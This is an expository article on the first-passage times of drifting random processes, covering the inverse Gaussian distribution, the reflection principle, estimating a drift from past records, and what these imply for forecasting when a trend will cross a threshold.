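# First-passage times of drifting random processes and forecasts of when a threshold will be crossed

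## What is a drifting random process, and what is its first-passage time?

A drifting random process is a quantity that moves by chance but tends in one direction. The price of a technology, the stress on a geological fault and the computing power used for the largest AI models all behave roughly like this. They change irregularly from year to year but trend in one direction over longer periods. The first-passage time of such a process is the time at which it first reaches a fixed level. Many ordinary forecasts concern a first-passage time. For example, someone who forecasts when a solar panel will cost half of what it costs today is predicting when a fluctuating price will first fall to a given level.

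*A First Look at First-Passage Processes* (Redner, 2022) introduces the subject with an investor who buys a share at 100 dollars. The price moves up or down by one dollar a day. The investor will sell at 200 dollars, and loses everything if the price reaches 0. By symmetry, the two outcomes are equally likely. The waiting time is much harder to guess. Redner's formula gives an average of 10,000 trading days, or about forty years.

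### From yearly steps to Brownian motion

That share price has no tendency to rise. One process that has such a tendency starts at zero and changes once a year, depending on a coin toss. Heads adds $\mu + \sigma$ to the total and tails adds $\mu - \sigma$. The average step is $\mu$, the **drift**. The standard deviation of the step, which measures how far a typical step lies from the average, is $\sigma$, the **volatility**. If $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 1, heads adds 1.25 and tails subtracts 0.75. Mathematicians call the running total a random walk with drift.

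After $n$ years the walk's average position is $n\mu$. The fluctuations grow more slowly because good years partly cancel bad ones. For independent steps the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so the variance after $n$ years is $n\sigma^2$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. This is why volatility is measured "per square-root year". With the numbers above, the average after four years is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so chance outweighs the trend. After a hundred years the average is 25 and the standard deviation is 10. The average equals the standard deviation when $n\mu = \sigma\sqrt{n}$, which happens at $n = (\sigma/\mu)^2$, here sixteen years. The standard deviation keeps growing after that, but the average grows faster.

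Nothing in nature waits for the end of the year, so the next step is to make the coin tosses more frequent and smaller. Cut each year into many short intervals and scale the steps so that a whole year still has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. As the intervals shrink, the coin drops out of the picture and the changes follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A history of the subject, *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007), describes this limit: a very long random walk on an ever finer grid comes to look like Brownian motion, the jitter of a small particle in a fluid. With a drift added, the process is

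$$X_t = \mu t + \sigma W_t,$$

the form that Pärna (2011), in *Inverse Gaussian Distribution*, uses with a different letter for the drift. Here $W_t$ is standard Brownian motion. It starts at zero, its changes over separate intervals are independent, and its value at time $t$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $t$.

Brownian motion also has continuous paths, so it cannot jump over a level without touching it. Real records consist of separate measurements, which can miss a crossing. Someone who measures a quantity every December will miss a crossing in March if the quantity has moved back across the level by then, and will date the first passage too late.

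### Why growth is counted in doublings

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage does not follow a straight line. It follows an exponential curve, and a fluctuation that would have been invisible early on becomes enormous later, simply because the quantity is larger. Taking logarithms removes both problems. If $Q_t$ is the quantity at time $t$, define

$$X_t = \log_2\left(\frac{Q_t}{Q_0}\right),$$

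which counts how many times the quantity has doubled since the start. Steady exponential growth is now a straight line, its slope is the number of doublings a year, and a shock that halves the quantity moves $X_t$ down by 1 whether the quantity is small or large.

A threshold 10 doublings away is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the present level. After five doublings, the quantity is halfway there on a logarithmic scale but has reached only 3 percent of the threshold in raw terms. After nine, it has reached 50 percent. Someone watching the raw number will therefore think that almost nothing is happening for most of the approach to the threshold.

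Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially, is the standard example. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) generalize it to the costs of other technologies and model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with downward drift. They prefer this to the more usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats every departure from the line as temporary noise. The two models can look alike on a chart of past data, but their forecasts differ after a bad year. Suppose that a quantity ends the year one doubling below its trend. If departures are temporary, next year's forecast is back on the old line. In the random walk, the loss persists and the whole expected path shifts down by one doubling. Because shocks accumulate in this way, forecast errors grow with the horizon even when the drift and volatility are known perfectly,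 as Farmer and Lafond point out.

A single example can illustrate most of the argument about crossings. The threshold is $a = 10$ doublings above the present level, and the volatility is 1 doubling per square-root year. The drift $\mu$ is either fast, at 1 doubling a year, or slow, at 0.25 doublings a year, so the doubling time is one year or four. Extending the trend in a straight line gives a crossing after $a/\mu$ years, which is 10 years with the fast drift and 40 with the slow one. A bad year that leaves the level one doubling below the trend delays the projected crossing by one year in the fast case and four in the slow case.

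A volatility of 1 is large. The quantity falls in about 16 percent of years with the fast drift and in 40 percent with the slow drift. With the slow drift, roughly one decade in five ends lower than it began, and someone living through such a decade could reasonably doubt that there was a trend.

### The first-passage time

Write $T$ for the first-passage time. For a process that starts at zero and a threshold at $a > 0$,

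$$T = \inf\{t \ge 0 : X_t \ge a\},$$

where "inf" picks out the earliest time at which the condition holds. If there is no such time, $T$ is infinite. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, adopt the same convention for a general process and a general set of target states, and it has practical uses: some patients recover from the disease that might have killed them, and some share prices never reach 100 dollars. Whether the process rises to a ceiling or falls to a floor makes no difference to the mathematics, since one is the mirror image of the other.

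It is easy to confuse the first-passage time with a question about position. "Will the quantity be above the threshold in ten years?" asks where the process is on one date. "Will it have crossed within ten years?" asks about the whole path up to that date. Redner links the two with a formula for a walk on a grid. Let $P(r,t)$ be the probability of being at site $r$ at time $t$, and $F(r,t)$ the probability of arriving there for the first time at $t$. For a site other than the starting point,

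$$P(r,t) = \sum_{t' \le t} F(r,t')\,P(0,t-t').$$

A walk that is at $r$ at time $t$ must have first reached $r$ at some time $t'$, no later than $t$, and then returned or stayed there over the remaining $t - t'$. In the fast example, the probability of being above the threshold at year ten is exactly 50 percent, but the probability of having crossed it by then is 56 percent, because some paths cross and then fall back.

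Since $T$ is random, a forecast of it is a distribution over dates, which can be summarized by a single number in several ways. The **mean** is the average of $T$ over all the histories that the model allows, each weighted by its probability. The **median** is the date by which the crossing has an even chance of having happened. A **quantile** generalizes the median to other probabilities, so the 90 percent quantile is the date by which the probability of a crossing reaches 90 percent. These numbers can differ widely. With the slow drift, the mean is 40 years, the median is about 33, and the 90 percent quantile is about 72. The mean is higher than the median because crossings can come very late but cannot come before year zero.

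How late such stragglers cross depends on the tail of the distribution, the probability $P(T > t)$ that the crossing has still not happened by a late date $t$. In an exponential tail, that probability falls by about the same factor over each further period of equal length. A **heavy tail** falls more slowly than any exponential, usually like a power of time. Redner's basic case, a diffusing particle with no drift, has a heavy tail. With zero drift, the median crossing time in the running example is about 220 years. At late dates, the remaining probability halves each time $t$ quadruples, so a quarter of histories have not crossed after 1,000 years and 8 percent have not after 10,000. Redner shows that the mean is infinite, although every quantile below 100 percent is a finite date.

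Even so, Redner's particle arrives **almost surely**, which means with probability one. The word "almost" is there because never arriving is logically possible but has probability zero, like getting tails forever when tossing a fair coin. This certainty depends on the model's assumptions. If the drift might change next year, or the quantity has a ceiling, the result does not apply.

A quantity that rises on average is not certain to reach a higher threshold, because what matters is the drift of its logarithm. Suppose the volatility is again 1, but the logarithm drifts down by 0.25 doublings a year. The average of the raw quantity still grows by about 7 percent a year, because a few histories with very large gains outweigh all the shrinking ones. Lee and Whitmore's survey gives a formula for a process that drifts away from its boundary. By that formula, the probability that this quantity ever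 reaches 1,024 times its present level is $e^{-5}$, or less than 1 percent.

### Origins of the problem

Several fields arrived at first passage separately. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier introduced the random walker in his 1900 thesis, *The Theory of Speculation*, and asked when a share would first reach a given price. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg modelled an insurer's total claims in a 1903 thesis. In 1926, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*, he studied the probability of ruin, which is the first passage of a company's funds below zero. The physicists Erwin Schrödinger and Marian Smoluchowski each derived the first-passage distribution of Brownian motion with drift in 1915, as Marshall and Olkin (2007) recount in *The Inverse Gaussian Distribution*. They also trace the distribution through Hugo Hadwiger's population studies of 1940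 and an early application to clinical trials by the statistician Maurice Tweedie in 1941. Tweedie's note *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945) began from a way of counting blood cells in which the observer stops at a fixed number of cells. He named the distribution "inverse Gaussian" because the function that generates its cumulants (numbers such as the mean and variance) has an inverse relation to the corresponding function for the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Koziol, in *Introduction*, dates the name to 1947, though other accounts give 1945. Abraham Wald met the same distribution in sequential testing, where a statistician adds up evidence item by item and stops once the total passes a limit. Wald (1946), in *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations*, bounds the average number of items this takes. Tweedie (1957), in *Statistical Properties of Inverse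 Gaussian Distributions. I*, worked out how to estimate the distribution's parameters from data. Engineers have since used first passage to model the wear and failure of equipment, and Lee and Whitmore cite a model of strikes in which the gap between management and labour drifts towards zero and the strike ends when it gets there. In neuroscience, Gerstein and Mandelbrot (1964), in *Random Walk Models for the Spike Activity of a Single Neuron*, treated a nerve cell's firing as a random walk towards a barrier and could describe a wide range of activity with two parameters. Researchers still often fit the inverse Gaussian to the intervals between spikes, as *Variability and Randomness of the Instantaneous Firing Rate* notes.

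### Three claims about a crossing

People who say that a trend "will get there" may mean that it will cross the threshold at some time, by a stated date, or near a stated date. These are claims about $P(T < \infty)$, $P(T \le t)$, and the probability that $T$ falls in a window around $t$, respectively. The three probabilities differ in the running example. The figures below come from the inverse Gaussian distribution, assuming the forecaster knows the drift and volatility exactly.

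| Claim | Fast drift (1 doubling a year) | Slow drift (0.25 doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|
| The crossing happens at some time | 100% | 100% |
| It happens within 20 years | 99% | 19% |
| It happens within 5 years of the ruler's date (year 10 or year 40) | 91% | 16% |

Treating the three claims as interchangeable does little harm when the drift is fast, since all three are very probable, but it is a serious mistake when the drift is slow. The crossing is just as certain then, but a forecaster who predicts it will happen within five years of year 40 will be wrong about five times in six.

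The claims also differ in what could refute them. A forecast of a crossing near year 40 can fail because the crossing comes too early or too late. A forecast of a crossing within 20 years fails only if there is no crossing by year 20, so its outcome is known by then. No finite wait can refute the claim that a crossing will happen at some time. If there has been no crossing by year 80, someone who believes in the slow drift can correctly say that this had some probability under the model, and that the model still implies an eventual crossing with probability one.

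## Why is the crossing certain when its date is not?

A process with a known positive drift crosses every threshold because its average rate of change settles down to the drift. The proof rests on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent draws approaches their expected value. For Brownian motion with drift, the average change per year up to time $t$ is $X_t/t$, and

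$$\frac{X_t}{t} \to \mu \quad \text{almost surely.}$$

*The Reflection Principle. The Distribution of the Maximum. Brownian motion with drift* (MIT lecture notes, 2013) derives this from the fact that $W_t/t$ tends to 0. If $\mu$ is positive, then on almost every path $X_t/t$ tends to $\mu$, so there is a time $s$ after which $X_t$ stays above $\mu t/2$. Since $\mu t/2$ is at least $a$ from time $2a/\mu$ onwards, the path is above the threshold $a$ after the later of $s$ and $2a/\mu$. The path starts at zero and cannot jump, so it must have passed through $a$ at some finite time, and $T$ is finite.

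This argument holds for any volatility and any distance to the threshold. A higher volatility tends to make $s$ later, and a farther threshold makes $2a/\mu$ later, but both dates stay finite. The date $s$ also varies from path to path. The law of large numbers guarantees that $s$ exists but doesn't limit how late it can be, so a crossing can be certain without having a predictable date.

A cruder argument gives some numbers. A process that has not crossed by time $t$ must be below $a$ at time $t$, so

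$$P(T > t) \le P(X_t < a) = \Phi\left(\frac{a-\mu t}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The trend $\mu t$ eventually outgrows the fluctuations $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, and the bound goes to zero. In the slow version of the running example (a threshold 10 doublings away, a volatility of 1 and a drift of 0.25 doublings a year), it is 6.7 percent at year 100 and about three in a million at year 400. The probability of never crossing is no larger than any of these bounds, so it is zero. All of this assumes a known, constant drift and a process that nothing caps or interrupts.

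### Without drift

The crossing is still certain if the drift is zero, but the law of large numbers doesn't prove it. The law shows only that $X_t/t$ tends to zero, and a process could satisfy that without ever reaching $a$. The proof uses the **reflection principle** instead.

Take a driftless path that reaches $a$ at some time before $t$. At the moment of crossing it stands exactly at $a$, and its later movements are a fresh Brownian motion, independent of how it got there. By symmetry, it is as likely to be above $a$ at time $t$ as below it. Any path that is above $a$ at time $t$ must have crossed. So the paths above $a$ at time $t$ make up exactly half of those that have crossed, and

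$$P(T \le t) = 2P(\sigma W_t \ge a) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right)\right].$$

The reflection principle gets its name from a picture of the same argument. Reflecting each path about the level $a$ from the moment it first reaches $a$ turns every path that ends above the level into an equally likely one that ends below it.

With the threshold at 10 and a volatility of 1, the standard deviation at year 100 is 10. The process has a 16 percent chance of being above the threshold at that time and a 32 percent chance of having crossed it by then. As $t$ grows, $a/(\sigma\sqrt{t})$ approaches zero, so $\Phi(a/(\sigma\sqrt{t}))$ approaches one half and the probability of having crossed approaches one.

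The mean waiting time is infinite, and Gut (2012), in *Anscombe’s Theorem Stopped Random Walks Applications*, has an example that shows why. Toss a fair coin, add 1 for heads and subtract 1 for tails, and stop when the total first reaches 1. Wald's identity, a result from sequential testing, relates the total $S_T$ at the stopping time to the average step:

$$E[S_T] = \mu\,E[T].$$

By Wald's identity, if the mean of $T$ is finite, the average total at stopping equals the average step times $E[T]$. Here the total at stopping is always 1 and the average step is 0, so a finite mean would give $1 = 0 \times E[T]$, which is impossible. The mean must therefore be infinite. In the running example with zero drift, suppose we stop the clock after 10,000 years and record 10,000 for every history that has not crossed. The average recorded wait is about 1,500 years. If we stop the clock after a million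 years instead, the average is about 16,000 years, and it keeps growing with the square root of the cut-off.

Differentiating the probability above with respect to $t$ gives the density of the crossing time, the probability per unit of time that the crossing happens at date $t$:

$$f_0(t) = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\left(-\frac{a^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right).$$

At late dates the exponential factor is close to 1 and the density falls as $t^{-3/2}$, producing the heavy tail. This tail does not require normally distributed changes. *First-Passage Times for Walks with Non-i.i.d. Increments* compares Brownian motion with driftless random walks whose independent steps have any finite variance, and in each case the probability that the threshold has not yet been crossed eventually falls as one over the square root of time.

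### Adding the drift

With a drift, the symmetry fails because a path that has just touched the threshold is more likely to go up than down. Privault (2024), in *Maximum of Brownian Motion*, handles the drift by keeping the driftless paths and changing their probabilities. This method is called a change of measure, and Girsanov's theorem is the general result.

The idea is easiest to follow over one short interval of length $\Delta t$, in which the process moves by $\Delta x$. Without drift, the density of that move is proportional to $\exp(-\Delta x^2/2\sigma^2\Delta t)$. With drift, it is proportional to $\exp(-(\Delta x-\mu\Delta t)^2/2\sigma^2\Delta t)$. Dividing the second by the first leaves

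$$\exp\left(\frac{\mu\,\Delta x}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\mu^2\Delta t}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

To find how much more probable the drift makes a whole path, multiply these ratios over all its intervals. The moves add up to the total displacement and the intervals add up to the total time, so the weight of a path is

$$L_t = \exp\left(\frac{\mu X_t}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\mu^2 t}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Two paths that end at the same height after the same time get the same weight, even if they took different routes.

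At the moment of first crossing, every path stands at height $a$. All paths that first cross at time $t$ therefore get the same factor, $\exp(\mu a/\sigma^2 - \mu^2 t/2\sigma^2)$, and multiplying the driftless density by it gives the answer. The exponents combine into a square:

$$f(t) = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right).$$

This is the inverse Gaussian density, in the form that *Inverse Gaussian Distribution, Introduction and Applications* (2025) gives for a general volatility. Compared with zero drift, a positive drift raises the density before time $2a/\mu$ and lowers it afterward. In the fast example, where the drift is 1 doubling a year, that time is year 20. Drift makes the density about 150 times larger at year 10 and smaller by a factor of more than $10^{17}$ at year 100.

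Privault takes a longer route to the probability of crossing by a given date, through the joint distribution of the final position and the highest level reached. Huang, in *STAT253/317 Lecture 25*, gets there without Girsanov's theorem. Once the end of a path is known, the drift has no further effect on the probabilities of the routes leading to it. Huang can therefore work with the driftless process, where reflection applies, and finds that a path that ends at $x$, below the threshold, has crossed it along the way with probability

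$$\exp\left(-\frac{2a(a-x)}{\sigma^2 t}\right).$$

This also measures how often yearly records miss a crossing. If a quantity with a volatility of 1 is half a doubling below the threshold in two successive Decembers, the probability that it crossed the threshold and came back in between is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61 percent.

Averaging over all the possible end points gives the distribution function:

$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu t-a}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right) + e^{2\mu a/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\left(\frac{-a-\mu t}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right).$$

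The first term is the probability of being above the threshold at time $t$. The second is the probability of having crossed it and fallen back by then. In the fast example, these probabilities are 50 percent and 6 percent at year ten.

The same formula covers every drift. As $t$ goes to infinity, the terms tend to 1 and 0 if the drift is positive, to one half each if it is zero, and to 0 and $e^{-2|\mu|a/\sigma^2}$ if it is negative. Hence

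$$P(T<\infty) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mu \ge 0,\\ e^{-2|\mu|a/\sigma^2} & \text{if } \mu < 0.\end{cases}$$

Mazzolo (2023), in *First-passage time distribution of a Brownian motion*, states this result for a volatility of 1. The exponent in the MIT notes has $\sigma$ where it should have $\sigma^2$, which changes the result unless the volatility is 1.

For a drift of −0.25, the probability of ever crossing is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 percent, as in the previous section. If the quantity declines by only 0.05 doublings a year, the probability rises to $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent, because fluctuations can carry a slowly declining quantity a long way up before the decline outweighs them.

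The form is exponential because a path that rises 10 doublings must first rise 5 and then, starting afresh, rise 5 more. The probability of rising 10 is therefore the square of the probability of rising 5. The highest level the process ever reaches follows an exponential distribution with mean $\sigma^2/2|\mu|$, which is 2 doublings for a drift of −0.25 and 10 doublings for a drift of −0.05. For steps that are not normal, the same exponential holds approximately when the negative drift is small, as *Local limit theorem for the maximum of a random walk in the heavy-traffic regime* recounts. This result came from the study of queues, where a customer's waiting time has the same distribution as the maximum of a random walk.

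The density for a negative drift is also $e^{-2|\mu|a/\sigma^2}$ times the density for the positive drift of the same size, so among paths that do cross, crossing times have the same distribution in both cases. Only 0.7 percent of paths ever climb 10 doublings against a drift of −0.25, and those that do take 40 years on average, the same as with a drift of +0.25. A historian who studied only quantities that had reached their thresholds could not tell from the waiting times whether they had drifted up or down. Mazzolo adds that, when the drift is negative, two other families of random processes have the same first-passage distribution even though their drifts change with time and position, so waiting times alone do not identify the process.

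### The mean, the spread and the tail

When the drift $\mu$ is positive, Wald's identity gives the mean crossing time $E[T]$. A continuous path is exactly at the threshold $a$ when it crosses, so $a = \mu E[T]$ and $E[T] = a/\mu$. This is the same date you would get by extending the trend line to the threshold.

The other moments come from the average of $e^{-sT}$, the Laplace transform of the distribution. *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) gives it for a volatility of 1, and with the volatility written in it is

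$$E\left[e^{-sT}\right] = \exp\left(-\frac{a}{\sigma^2}\left(\sqrt{\mu^2+2s\sigma^2}-\mu\right)\right).$$

Differentiating the logarithm of this expression at $s=0$, once for the mean, twice for the variance and three times for the asymmetry, gives

$$E[T] = \frac{a}{\mu}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{a\sigma^2}{\mu^3}, \qquad \text{skewness} = \frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt{a\mu}}.$$

Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a longer right tail. The skewness of the crossing time is always three times its relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, or $\sigma/\sqrt{a\mu}$. The distribution is therefore strongly skewed when the relative spread is large.

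Statisticians often write the distribution with two other parameters, the mean $a/\mu$ and the shape $a^2/\sigma^2$, as Pärna does. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026) uses the same pair for particles that drift towards a receiver. Tweedie describes the shape as a measure of relative precision. The squared relative spread is the mean divided by the shape. In the running example the shape is 100 for both drifts, so the squared relative spread is 10/100 for the fast drift and 40/100 for the slow one.

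Higher volatility makes both early and very late crossings more likely without changing the mean crossing time, so the mean alone can mislead. If volatility in the slow example triples to 3, the mean stays at 40 years, but the median falls from 33 to about 15 because large fluctuations push many paths over the threshold early. The mean doesn't fall with it because a minority of paths fall early and take a very long time to recover. The date by which 95 percent of paths have crossed moves from year 89 to about year 160.

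Even so, with a known positive drift the tail is exponential and every moment is finite. The distribution is wide and skewed, but it is not heavy-tailed. The Laplace transform shows this, since its square root stays real for negative $s$ down to $-\mu^2/2\sigma^2$, and $E[e^{rT}]$ is therefore finite for every $r$ up to $\mu^2/2\sigma^2$. At late dates, the probability of still waiting behaves like

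$$P(T>t) \approx C\,t^{-3/2}e^{-\mu^2t/2\sigma^2},$$

for some constant $C$. This is the driftless density's power of time multiplied by an exponential, and the exponential wins.

The exponential decay can be slow. It reduces the probability of not having crossed by 39 percent a year with the fast drift, but by only 3.1 percent a year with the slow drift, which halves it every 22 years. The power of time makes the probability fall somewhat faster. With the slow drift, 3.2 percent of paths have still not crossed after 100 years, and 0.07 percent after 200. With zero drift, the figures are 68 and 52 percent. For paths that have not crossed by a late date, the expected further wait approaches $2\sigma^2/\mu^2$, which is 2 years with the fast drift and 32 with the slow.

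### The running example in full

The density and the distribution function give the following figures for a threshold 10 doublings away and a volatility of 1.

| | Fast drift (1 doubling a year) | Slow drift (0.25 doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely date (peak of the density) | year 8.6 | year 23 |
| Median | 9.5 years | 33 years |
| Mean | 10 years | 40 years |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 years | 25 years |
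| Relative spread | 32% | 63% |
| Skewness | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Middle 90% of crossings | years 6 to 16 | years 13 to 89 |
| Not yet crossed at twice the mean | 0.8% | 7% |

With the fast drift, the three central dates lie within a year and a half of each other, so it hardly matters which one a forecaster quotes. With the slow drift, they span 17 years. The density peaks in year 23, the median is year 33, and the trend line reaches the threshold in year 40. Forecasters could quote any of these dates and still be using the same model correctly. The trend-line date is late in the sense that 62 percent of paths cross before it.

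The slow drift is a quarter of the fast one, so the mean crossing time is four times as long. The standard deviation is eight times as long, because the variance is inversely proportional to the cube of the drift. The 90 percent interval widens from 10 years to 76. The crossing is much harder to date when the trend is slower, even for someone who knows the drift exactly, and estimating the drift from a record adds more uncertainty.

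### Near and far thresholds

To climb 10 doublings, a continuous path must first climb one, then another, and so on, with each climb starting exactly where the last one ended. Because the changes are independent, the process starts afresh each time. The crossing time is therefore the sum of ten independent waiting times with the same distribution. Their means and variances add, so the mean and variance of the crossing time are proportional to the distance, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

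| Threshold (slow drift) | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling away | 4 years | 8 years | 200% |
| 10 doublings away | 40 years | 25 years | 63% |
| 40 doublings away | 160 years | 51 years | 32% |
| 100 doublings away | 400 years | 80 years | 20% |

As the threshold gets farther away, the error in the forecast date grows in years but shrinks as a share of the wait. The date of the next doubling is therefore the hardest to predict in relative terms. The mean wait is 4 years but the median is only about 1.4, because random fluctuations carry many paths across such a near threshold almost immediately, while other paths fall first and take decades to reach it.

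As the distance $a$ to the threshold grows, the ratio $T/a$ tends to $1/\mu$ almost surely. Gut proves this for random walks. It follows from the law of large numbers, because if the average number of doublings per year converges, so does the average number of years per doubling. Distant dates are still not safe to quote, since a standard deviation of 80 years is small relative to a 400-year wait but longer than most people's working lives.

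Two thresholds with the same ruler date can also have very different spreads. If $D = a/\mu$ is the time until that date, the standard deviation of the crossing time is $(\sigma/\mu)\sqrt{D}$. A threshold 40 doublings away with the fast drift and one 10 doublings away with the slow drift both have a mean of 40 years, but the standard deviation is 6 years for the first and 25 years for the second. The squared relative spread is $(\sigma/\mu)^2/D$, where $(\sigma/\mu)^2$ is the time at which the accumulated drift equals the standard deviation of the fluctuations. For the slow drift, this is 16 years. The ruler date is precise in relative terms only if $D$ is many times larger than $(\sigma/\mu)^2$.

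### Steps that are not normal

The crossing is certain even if yearly changes are not normally distributed, and real ones rarely are. The law of large numbers holds for independent steps with any common distribution that has a finite mean. If that mean is positive, the walk eventually passes every level.

The mean waiting time needs a small correction. A random walk moves in jumps and usually lands somewhat beyond the threshold, by an amount called the **overshoot**. It cannot exceed the last step, since the walk was still below the threshold before taking it. If $R$ is the overshoot, then $S_T = a+R$ and Wald's identity gives

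$$E[T] = \frac{a+E[R]}{\mu}.$$

The coin-tossing walk of the previous section (up 1.25 or down 0.75) has the slow drift and a volatility of 1. It overshoots a threshold of 10 by about 0.4 doublings on average, which raises the mean crossing time to nearly 42 years, compared with 40 for Brownian motion. For steps that do not lie on a regular grid, Alsmeyer (1999), in *Two Comparison Theorems for Nonlinear First Passage Times and Their Linear Counterparts*, gives the limiting distribution of the overshoot, which does not depend on the distance to the threshold. The time added by overshoot therefore becomes a smaller share of the mean as that distance grows. For the coin, overshoot still adds less than two years when the threshold is 100 doublings away and the mean is about 400 years.

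The spread carries over as well. Gut and Alsmeyer both state a central limit theorem for first-passage times. If the steps have a finite variance $\sigma^2$, then for distant thresholds

$$\frac{T-a/\mu}{\sqrt{a\sigma^2/\mu^3}}$$

is approximately standard normal. The denominator is the standard deviation of the inverse Gaussian. Gut's proof starts from the position of the walk when it stops, which is close to $a$. After about $a/\mu$ steps, the accumulated fluctuation has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{a/\mu}$. The walk covers $\mu$ per step on average, so dividing by $\mu$ turns that error in position into an error in time.

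The normal approximation is reliable only when the threshold is distant enough. For the slow example, it puts the middle 90 percent of crossings between two years before the present and year 82, and assigns almost 6 percent of the probability to a crossing in the past. The inverse Gaussian is usually a better choice at such distances because it keeps the skewness and excludes negative times. Basu's *Invariance theorems for first passage time random variables* justifies using it with other kinds of steps. If the steps have finite variance, suitably rescaled first-passage times converge to those of Brownian motion, with or without a positive drift.

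The exponential tail requires more than a finite variance. *Exponential Moments of First Passage Times and Related Quantities for Random Walks* (Iksanov and Meiners, 2010) cites C. C. Heyde's 1964 theorem that, for a walk with positive drift, the waiting time has an exponential tail if and only if the downward steps do. The size of the upward steps does not affect this. The paper also gives the exact rate of decay when the condition holds. For the slow coin walk, the rate is 3.1 percent a year, the same as for Brownian motion to that precision.

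Heyde's condition fails when a quantity usually rises but occasionally collapses, and the sizes of the collapses follow a power law. A single collapse that undid 50 doublings would add 200 years to the expected wait at the slow drift. The crossing is still certain as long as the average step is positive, but the waiting time has a heavy tail even though the drift is known.

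## How well does a past record reveal the drift?

The previous section treated the drift as known. A forecaster usually has only a record of past values and must estimate the drift from it, most simply by taking the average change per year. For a record that covers the last $m$ years, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{X_0 - X_{-m}}{m},$$

where $X_0$ is the present level and $X_{-m}$ is the level at the start of the record. The levels in between do not appear because they cancel when you add up the yearly changes. The total change over $m$ years has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{m}$. Dividing by $m$ gives the **standard error** of the estimate, which measures how far it typically lies from the true drift:

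$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, derives this for stock returns and points out that measuring more often does not improve the estimate of the drift. Ten years of daily prices give the same estimate as ten years of yearly prices, since both records begin and end at the same values. More frequent measurement does improve the estimate of volatility, because every extra measurement shows another fluctuation. By Merton's calculation, the standard error of an estimated variance is about nineteen times larger with yearly data than with daily data from the same period. A short record with frequent measurements can therefore give a precise estimate of the volatility and still reveal very little about the drift.

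In the running example, the volatility is 1 doubling per square-root year and the drift is either 1 or 0.25 doublings a year.

| Length of record | Standard error (doublings a year) | Fast drift, in standard errors from zero | Slow drift, in standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 16 years | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 64 years | 0.125 | 8 | 2 |
| 256 years | 0.0625 | 16 | 4 |

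After 16 years, the fast drift is hard to mistake for chance, because a process with no drift would climb that steeply in only about 3 records out of 100,000. The slow drift is easy to mistake for chance, since 16 percent of records with no drift would climb at least as steeply. Even if the slow drift is real, 16 percent of 16-year records end lower than they began, and a forecaster who extended one of those trends would wrongly conclude that the quantity was falling.

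For the estimated drift to be $z$ standard errors from zero, the record must last $(z\sigma/\mu)^2$ years. A drift one quarter as fast requires a record sixteen times as long, and better instruments do not shorten the record needed.

The drift of the American stock market is still uncertain, even though its record is long by economic standards. In the 52 years of returns that Merton uses, from 1926 to 1978, stocks earned about 8 percent a year more than Treasury bills, with an average volatility of about 20 percent. The formula gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a long-run premium from about 3 to 14 percent. Estimates from shorter records are much less stable. In a version of Merton's model with a constant premium, dropping the first three years of a 16-year record changed the estimate by 44 percent.

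### From the drift to the level, and from the level to the date

A forecast of the level $\tau$ years ahead extends the estimated trend to $X_0 + \hat\mu\tau$. It can be wrong because the estimated drift is wrong, and because new fluctuations will accumulate between now and then. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond write the error as the sum of these two parts:

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + \text{fluctuations over the next } \tau \text{ years}.$$

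The first part has variance $\tau^2\sigma^2/m$, because an error in the slope grows in proportion to the horizon. The second has variance $\tau\sigma^2$. The first depends only on past fluctuations and the second only on future ones, so they are independent and their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

Future fluctuations and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the forecast error when the horizon is as long as the record. Most of the error comes from future fluctuations, which no amount of past data could remove, at shorter horizons and from not knowing the drift at longer ones. With a volatility of 1 and a 16-year record, the standard deviation of a forecast 10 years ahead is 4.0 doublings, compared with 3.2 if the drift were known. At 40 years it is 11.8 doublings, compared with 6.3.

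Someone forecasting a crossing needs the error in years. As before, dividing an error in level by the drift turns it into an error in time. Doing this for the forecast error at the trend-line date, $D = a/\mu$, gives an approximate date error:

$$\mathrm{SD}(\text{date}) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{D + \frac{D^2}{m}}.$$

If the record is very long, the second term under the root vanishes and the expression becomes the standard deviation of the inverse Gaussian. With a 16-year record, the error in the crossing date is 4.0 years around year 10 for the fast drift and 47 years around year 40 for the slow drift. The slow-drift error is nearly twice the 25 years it would be if the drift were known.

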